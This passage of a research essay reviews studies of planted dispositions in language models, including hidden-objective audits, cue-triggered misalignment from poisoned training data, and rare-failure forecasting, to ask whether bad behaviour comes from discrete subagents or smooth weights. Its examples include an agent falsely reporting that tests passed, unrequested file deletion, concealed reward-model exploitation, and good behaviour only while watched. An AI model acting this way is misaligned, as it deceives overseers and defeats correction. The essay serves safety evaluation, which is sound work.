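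To see whether the training had worked, they asked each model for 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights with a logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. They also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models before training. When they trained the models to report half the characters' weights correctly, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

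The planted weights here are graded, but a name in the prompt selects them, so the experiment also resembles a switching model with 100 settings. The design can't distinguish these interpretations because each character only ever chose one kind of thing. A single list of 500 weights, with no switching, would produce the same choices. If Macbeth and Thor had both chosen condos, with different weights, the models would have needed the name to select the right weights.

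Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, planted one disposition per model. They wrote 1,000 everyday scenarios for depression and 1,000 for paranoia, each with two healthy and two unhealthy responses, and trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B to answer with only the number of an unhealthy response. They trained a control version to pick healthy responses. They then measured how much probability each model gave to gloomy or suspicious answers in questionnaires and unfinished sentences. The training changed these probabilities, and the two dispositions had partly different effects. The measurements are graded, but Milano and Marocco never specified preference weights, so an analyst could use the measurements to check the direction of an estimate but not its size. The result is still useful for the four-model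 design because it suggests that training on bare choices can produce a disposition that carries over to a different format.

Character training is broader. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues used written descriptions to train eleven characters, including a humorous one and a malevolent one, into three open models. They measured the result partly by which traits the trained models preferred to express, and found clear shifts that held up under adversarial prompting better than characters created by prompts or steering did. They never specified whether the underlying preferences should be discrete or graded. The same gap makes it hard to interpret the failure of the Assistant's probe on the retrained Qwen sadist.

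An engineer testing whether a class is stable across tasks could get different answers about the same planted trait, depending on which layers learned it. Mukherjee and colleagues, who treat a planted persona as a graded rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers, also tried training only three neighbouring layers at a time. For models trained on unsafe medical advice, the slope of the line relating unsafe medical answers to unsafe do-it-yourself answers was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Sycophancy spread about equally in both cases.

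Training can also leave old preferences in place. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three versions of a model, one trained to serve the grader of its work, one the user, and one OpenAI's leadership. The user version learned its aim least well. On questions about its preferences, it still claimed to serve the grader 5% of the time and the leadership 7% of the time, whereas the other two versions named a wrong authority at most 2% of the time. In earlier attempts to train the user version, the model had reasoned that system instructions outrank users, an idea absent from the training data. In the four-model design, a supposedly fixed model with leftover preferences like these might really have two sets of preferences, and the answer key would wrongly count an analyst's report of them as a false alarm. The answer key should therefore record what each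 model learned, as Plunkett and colleagues' regressions did, rather than what the trainers intended.

### Audits with a known answer

Auditing researchers have planted many other dispositions, usually to test whether an investigator can identify what a model is hiding. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, some with the help of sparse autoencoders.

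This planted disposition comes closest to a goal of all those discussed here, because the model also exploited flaws that its training had described without showing it exploiting them. That is some evidence of the flexible pursuit that separates a subagent from a habit. But nobody specified whether the objective should be a separate part of the model or a preference spread throughout it, and the teams didn't have to say which it was. The teams also had only one model to audit, so the game gives no false-alarm rate.

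*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark of 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours are always on, such as flattering the user. Others depend on a cue, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Two build up during a conversation, one of which makes the model increasingly peppy. These three kinds roughly correspond to the fixed, switching and sliding models, although the behaviours that build up could still jump at a different turn in each conversation.

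An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A second AI model counts the investigation as a success if any guess is right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best added tool, which used another model to write many snippets of text for the investigated model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and hurt on others.

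An agent gets credit for naming the behaviour, whether or not it can say what form the behaviour takes. It could get full credit for the peppy model without knowing whether the enthusiasm rose smoothly or in steps. It also loses no credit for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so there are no models without one on which to count false alarms. False alarms may be a problem, because steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads and cut its success rate to 22.3%.

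In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a random decision tree that used one to four of those pieces, so the rule to be recovered is known more exactly. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the others. Some models also learned to give true explanations of their decisions, some learned to give false ones, and the rest weren't taught to explain them.

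Reading a model's explanations worked as well as any method of examining its internals when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients (how much a small change in each input would change the answer) improved on using the ten decisions alone by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable improvement. In models with false explanations, the best gradient tool reached 78.7%. A simple program with no internal access reached 78.5% by assuming that the rule was a decision tree and taking a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions.

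Knowing the right form of the answer therefore helped almost as much as looking inside the model. An engineer who assumes that her agent has two classes gets the same advantage if she is right. *Pando* can't show how much the assumption hurts when it is wrong, because all 720 planted rules are discrete. Adding models that weigh the ten pieces of information smoothly would fix this, and the voting program would be a good first test for them.

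An older set of models resembles the switching kind. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, so the planted trait is discrete and has a known cue. They scored probes by how well these recovered the correct answer in Bob's contexts, and the best closed most of the gap between those contexts and the truthful ones. The models' behaviour switched cleanly, but much of what they represented as true could still be read in the same way. So a probe that transfers between contexts doesn't rule out a discrete switch, at least when the probe reads truth rather than preference.

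### Whether planted traits are too easy to find

The main objection to all this work is that a planted trait may be much easier to detect than one that arises in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give good evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models trained on narrow topics, 20 that they had trained to believe false facts and 13 from other researchers. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Converting that difference into words, or steering with it, often revealed the topic.

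An agent with this information correctly identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even when it could ask the model ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a network can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. When they removed the trace, the three models they tested got worse on their training data, and two of them got better on ordinary text. Broad training of the kind used to make a chatbot left little or no trace.

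This is a serious problem for a benchmark where the task is to identify what someone planted, but less so for the four-model design. All four kinds of model would learn from the same sort of bug-fixing jobs, so the trace would probably point to bug fixing in every one. It could reveal that a model had been through special training, but not whether its preferences switch or vary smoothly. The objection still applies to the mechanism, since a switch learned from a few thousand similar examples may be cruder and easier to find than one that formed gradually in ordinary training.

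Minder and colleagues tried to reduce the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one part unrelated text to ten parts planted data weakened the trace considerably, though in one model it also weakened the planted facts. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found this remedy unreliable. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

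Two more realistic kinds of training often made the quirks harder to find. In one, Szablewski and colleagues reran a stage of the model's original post-training with the quirk worked into its data. In the other, they trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in those trained on another model's answers. The models showed their quirks about equally often, so the strength of the behaviour can't explain most of the gap.

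Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, complicate the objection by showing that crude training can also make a trait harder to find. They argue that a planted model should keep its general abilities and write naturally, and many don't. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model, a sample of the *Pando* models scored 86% for chat quality and 47% for the naturalness of their reasoning. They also retested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models with the logit lens, a tool that turns a network's intermediate activations into predicted words. It found more quirk-related words in models that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The test covered only 19 small models and three quirks, but its result is reason not to assume that a more realistic model is always a harder test.

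Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the trained model's weights with the original's,

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}},$$

and choosing $q$ to keep the planted behaviour while losing as little else as possible. This would help to match the four kinds of model for strength. The trainers would have to check the answer key again afterwards, though, because the averaging could weaken one of a switching model's preference sets more than the other.

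The false-alarm rate measured on planted models could be as unrealistic as the hit rate, although most of this debate is about hits. A planted sliding model has one weight that follows one cue, whereas an ordinary model may have skewed responses, habits about answer format and a tendency to repeat itself, all of which can look like discrete types. A test that raises few false alarms on planted sliding models could therefore raise many more on ordinary ones. The hit rate could also fall. If it fell by the same factor as in Szablewski and colleagues' comparison, from 90% to about 36%, and false alarms stayed at 20%, only one positive finding in six would be right.

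The trainers should therefore make each of the four kinds of model by several methods and report the results for each method separately. They should also train some of the fixed and sliding models to show the irregular behavior of ordinary models. With five methods and 20 models of each kind per method, this would take 400 models, fewer than Zhong and colleagues trained for *Pando*.

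## When the distinction changes a safety decision

Telling discrete dispositions from a smoothly varying weight takes a lot of work, so an engineer should do it only when the answer would change what she does next. The answer might affect how long she tests an agent before release, how she repairs and monitors it, and whether she trusts its behaviour during training. As an example, suppose the bug-fixing agent sometimes reports that tests passed when it never ran them.

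### Testing for a rare disposition

Suppose a disposition to make false reports appears in 1% of episodes, and the agent is honest in all the others. The chance of missing the disposition in $n$ independent episodes is $0.99^n$, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,$$

or 299 episodes. The number needed is roughly three divided by the rate, so a disposition that appears in one episode in 100,000 would take about 300,000 episodes to find. If the disposition leads to a false report in only half of its episodes, 299 becomes 598. One sighting also gives the engineer little to study, and seeing at least five takes a little over 900 episodes.

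If a separate subagent produces the false reports, an evaluator can't predict them from honest episodes, however many she collects. If honesty is instead a weight that varies smoothly, some honest episodes will come close to a false report, and she can learn from those.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast from near misses. For each test query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if every response so far has been safe. They turn $p$ into a score $\psi$ and assume that, among the highest scores, the share of queries $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a log scale:

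$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b .$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. For example, suppose that among 1,000 bug-fixing jobs the highest probability of a false report is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and the line passes through both. Going from the riskiest job in a hundred to the riskiest in a thousand multiplies $-\log p$ by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. Going on to the riskiest in a million multiplies it by 0.75 three more times, giving $6.91\times0.75^3\approx2.91$, a probability of 5.4%. The engineer may never have seen a false report, but she can expect the riskiest of a million jobs to have about one chance in twenty of producing one.

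Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the extrapolation assumes the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. A discrete disposition with a rare trigger breaks the second assumption. Suppose one job in 10,000 involves payroll code, and the agent makes a false report on 90% of those jobs. A test of 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of including no payroll code, in which case the forecast would still be 5.4%. Yet a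 million jobs would include about a hundred that involve payroll code, each with a 90% chance of a false report.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, defining the risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, so the method can fail on ordinary data. This isn't evidence of discrete dispositions, because a smooth tail heavier than the line implies also makes the forecast too low.

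Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on, and greatly reduced the highest probability of a leak. But the training data included the rare attacks. An engineer who doesn't know about the payroll problem would need those jobs in her training data before this method could help.

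### Making a rare failure common

The safety decision also depends on what triggers the disposition. If random sampling triggers it in 1% of episodes whatever the job, repeating any job a few hundred times will probably reveal it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next word, but with 10,000 sampled answers per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

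Repeating every job thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues steer the model towards harmful answers. To correct for the steering, they weight each harmful answer by how much more or less probable it was under the original model than under the steered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the steered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the steered model seldom produces some of the original's failures, a few samples can get enormous weights and the estimate can collapse. If the agent has two bad dispositions and steering brings out only one, the estimate will usually leave out the other.

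Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the effect of safety training. If $p_M$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of the next token before and after that training, they sample from

$$p_\alpha\;\propto\;p_M^{\,1+\alpha}\,p_N^{\,-\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the safety-trained model and $\alpha=0$ gives the earlier one, while larger values exaggerate the difference until failures are common. Between −1 and 0, the result is exactly a logarithmic pool of the two models. The method measures the failure rate at one high value of $\alpha$, estimates how fast its logarithm changes there, and extrapolates back. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling, and the method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled samples.

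This method needs no mild failures, so it could find a discrete disposition that near misses would not reveal. But it assumes that the slope stays the same between the amplified models and the safety-trained one. With a failure rate of 12% at $\alpha=4.5$ and a hypothetical slope of 1.5, the safety-trained model's estimated rate is about 3 in 100,000, but a slope of 2 would make it about fifteen times lower. Amplification also did not always reproduce every form of failure when the models wrote longer code. Because amplification follows the direction in which safety training moved the model, it may miss a disposition that nobody knew to train against.

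### Repairing the agent

If an agent's false reports come from a separate part, an engineer can try to remove that part and leave the rest of the agent alone. If they come from a low weight on honesty, she has to raise the weight and check what else changes. Most developers will retrain the agent in either case, but the same test result after retraining can mean different things depending on the cause.

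Suppose retraining reduces the disposition's share of episodes from 1% to 0.01% without changing how the agent behaves in those episodes. Repeating the 299-episode test would have a 97% chance of finding nothing, but a million episodes would still include about a hundred with the old disposition. If retraining instead raised a preference weight, false reports would become less likely in every episode, and the engineer could also see the near misses become rarer.

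Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) how retraining can hide a problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when they changed "How do I make a quick buck?" to ask about the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, as were 8.7% of its answers to a question about boredom on a fishing trip.

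The effects were larger with insecure code. When it made up 20% of the training data and the rest was ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. But when they were told to format their answers as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples could also pass the standard test but misbehave after a coding cue. Inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, had a similar result. Statements like the one used in training could later trigger misalignment, even if they had the opposite meaning.

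Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn "conditional personas". The results would also fit a single tendency that gets stronger as the prompt looks more like the bad training data. Most answers were aligned even when the prompt contained a cue from that data, and the repairs often lowered the rate of misaligned answers to these prompts too, so they did more than hide the problem. An engineer can include cues from any known bad training data when she tests a repaired agent, whichever account is correct.

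Another approach to repair comes from the theorem by Lee and colleagues that favours bringing out a bad persona and then suppressing it. Their main text reports no experiment to support it. Let $A$ be the set of bad outcomes, and let $P$ and $P'$ be the agent's probabilities before and after a small update. Then

$$P'(A)-P(A)\approx\sum_o P(o)\,\log\frac{P'(o)}{P(o)}\,\big(\mathbf 1_A(o)-P(A)\big),$$

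where $\mathbf 1_A(o)$ is 1 for bad outcomes and 0 for the rest. The update does most good when it lowers the log-probability of the bad outcomes and changes little else. The theorem gives both strategies the same small budget for changing the model, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are).

The direction of an update affects how much it reduces the probability of bad outcomes. Suppose that probability is 1%, and the best possible update within the budget would cut it to 0.8%. If reinforcing the good persona changes log-probabilities in a pattern that correlates at only −0.5 with the bad outcomes, it achieves half that reduction, leaving the probability at 0.9%. Updating directly against the bad persona could recover some of the difference.

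The theorem applies even if the bad persona isn't a separate part, because it is about directions in which probabilities can move. It doesn't account for the danger of deliberately strengthening a bad persona. In Dubiński and colleagues' two-stage training, a rough version of the strategy, insecure code brought out the bad behaviour and helpful examples then only partly suppressed it. This result is a reason to want an experiment before following the advice, although it isn't a fair test of the theorem, because general helpful examples don't target the bad persona.

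### Monitoring the agent

A detector trained on one persona may fail on another, as the preference probe trained on the Assistant did on the sadist persona trained into Qwen. A single accuracy figure can hide such a failure. Suppose an engineer tests a detector on 1,000 known false reports, 950 from ordinary episodes and 50 from a rare class. If it catches 90% of the ordinary reports and 10% of the rare ones, its overall catch rate is 86%. If the rare class later accounts for most false reports, that rate will fall towards 10%.

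With a smooth weight, the detector could also fail at the extremes, but its accuracy would probably decline gradually as episodes became more extreme, so the engineer could notice the trend. If discrete classes are possible, she needs a separate catch rate for each, which requires examples from each. For a class she has never seen, she could use amplified or planted versions of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest probability of a bad response during deployment to see how close a model is to failing. But a rare class with its own trigger could go from safe to dangerous without that measure changing first.

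The decision to stop an episode after one false report is simpler. If the agent's chance $p$ of a false report stays fixed within an episode but differs between episodes, then after one false report the chance that the next report is also false is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}.$$

Suppose 1% of episodes belong to a class that makes false reports half the time, and the rest are honest. The first report in an episode is false 0.5% of the time, but after a false first report, the second is false 50% of the time. A smooth distribution of the false-report rate $p$ with the same mean and variance also gives 50%. In either case, the engineer should stop the episode after a false report and check the earlier ones. Her decision depends on whether the tendency to make false reports lasts through the episode.

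### Trusting behaviour during training

If the engineer trains the agent to stop making false reports, a preference weight should move in response, because it doesn't anticipate being changed. The improvement may still not carry over fully to unfamiliar jobs. A subagent that protected its own goal, however, might behave well only while it expected the engineer to be watching. She would then have to treat good behaviour in training as weak evidence of how the agent would behave in deployment, and rely on tests it couldn't recognise as tests.

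Good behaviour during training and bad behaviour elsewhere would not be enough to show that a subagent is acting strategically. Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved that way because of cues in the training data, and no strategy was needed. A better test would give the model information about oversight in a form it had never seen in training. For example, a document in the repository could mention that nobody reviews the project's logs. A model that relies on learned cues probably wouldn't react to a new kind of sentence, while a strategic agent should. The control would be a similar sentence unrelated to oversight.

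Even a clear result would show only that the agent acts strategically, which doesn't require subagents. A single agent with one set of preferences could hide them if it wanted to keep them. To support the claim that a part of the agent is responsible, the engineer would need to find, for example, that the agent protects its preference for speed in fast episodes but lets training change it in careful ones. Evidence of bargaining is also hard to interpret, because a single agent with limited time would make similar trade-offs between files. For this decision, whether anything in the agent plans around training matters more than how many parts it has.

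### Why an engineer might not need to choose

If both descriptions predict the same behaviour in deployment, a safeguard that limits the outcome works under either. The engineer can run the tests on a separate server, ignore the agent's own report, and deny the agent permission to delete files. These measures don't depend on why the agent would misbehave, and they take much less work than investigating its internal structure. I think this argument holds for any harm she can check or prevent from outside. It is weaker for harms that are hard to check, such as a subtle flaw in code that passes every test, and for conditions in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour.

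Voting between runs is another safeguard of this sort. If an agent fails on 10% of runs and the runs are independent, at least two of three runs will fail only 2.8% of the time. This is true whether a bad subagent controls a tenth of episodes or every episode has the same 10% risk. That figure no longer applies if the job itself triggers the failure, because all three runs may then fail together.

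The word "subagent" can also encourage people to see intentions in ordinary mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a project that looks for real incidents of AI scheming, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files without being asked to. The agent might have an aim that conflicts with the user's, or it might have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions. The project's automated classifier labels unclear cases as mundane errors. This is a sensible default for counting incidents, because false alarms would inflate the total, but a developer who applied it to one incident at a time could miss a rare disposition.

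She can rerun the episode many times from just before the deletion. If a clearer instruction stops the deletions, the agent probably misunderstood the original. If the agent restates the instruction correctly and still deletes the files, she can check whether the deletions consistently help it finish sooner. If they do, that suggests a preference for speed, whether or not the preference belongs to a separate part of the agent.

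### Failures with no stable cause

Perhaps many failures don't come from any stable preference. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which is consistent across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes between them. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each.

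Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, where accuracy was similar, so the extra reasoning that harder questions require does not fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, though a badly specified training objective could still produce consistent errors.

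If they are right, searching for a bad subagent will often be a waste of time. But their measure would also classify the work of a stable subagent as incoherent. Take a coding test that the agent passes with probability $q$. With a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared error splits into

$$\underbrace{1-q}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{q(1-q)}{1-q}=q .$$

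If a subagent controls 10% of episodes and deliberately breaks the test in all of them, $q$ is 0.9 and 90% of the error counts as incoherent. An agent that fails at random 10% of the time gets the same score. Running several such tests in each episode would distinguish the two cases, as with the misaligned conversations discussed earlier.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that a model can have high incoherence and still make hardly any errors. A reply on behalf of the research team accepts some of the criticism and says the team studied consistency between attempts, but not whether errors within one transcript are correlated. A further post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. The Hot Mess results are good evidence that errors become less repeatable as tasks get longer, and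 they make random failure a serious alternative to both subagents and smoothly varying preference weights. Ruling out a stable part would require measurements within transcripts.

### Which decisions depend on the answer

| Decision | Does it depend on the distinction? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast rare failures from near misses | Yes | A rare type may produce no near misses |
| Remove a disposition instead of retraining the agent | Yes | There has to be a separable part to remove |
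| Validate a detector on the default persona only | Partly | It depends on whether the types share an internal representation |
| Trust good behaviour during training | Partly | Strategy requires a goal, but one agent with no subagents could have it |
| Stop an episode after one false report | No | Any tendency that lasts through the episode justifies it |
| Test a repaired agent with cues from its bad training data | No | A gate and a steep smooth response can both pass standard tests |
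| Limit permissions and run the tests on a separate server | No | These limit the harm whatever its cause |

When a decision does depend on the distinction, an engineer who prepares for discrete dispositions when the weight is smooth will run more tests than she needs and may look for a part that isn't there. Assuming a smooth weight when the agent has a rare disposition may lead her to release it based on a forecast that left out its worst behaviour. If the harm would be serious and she can't limit it from outside, unnecessary testing is usually the less serious mistake.
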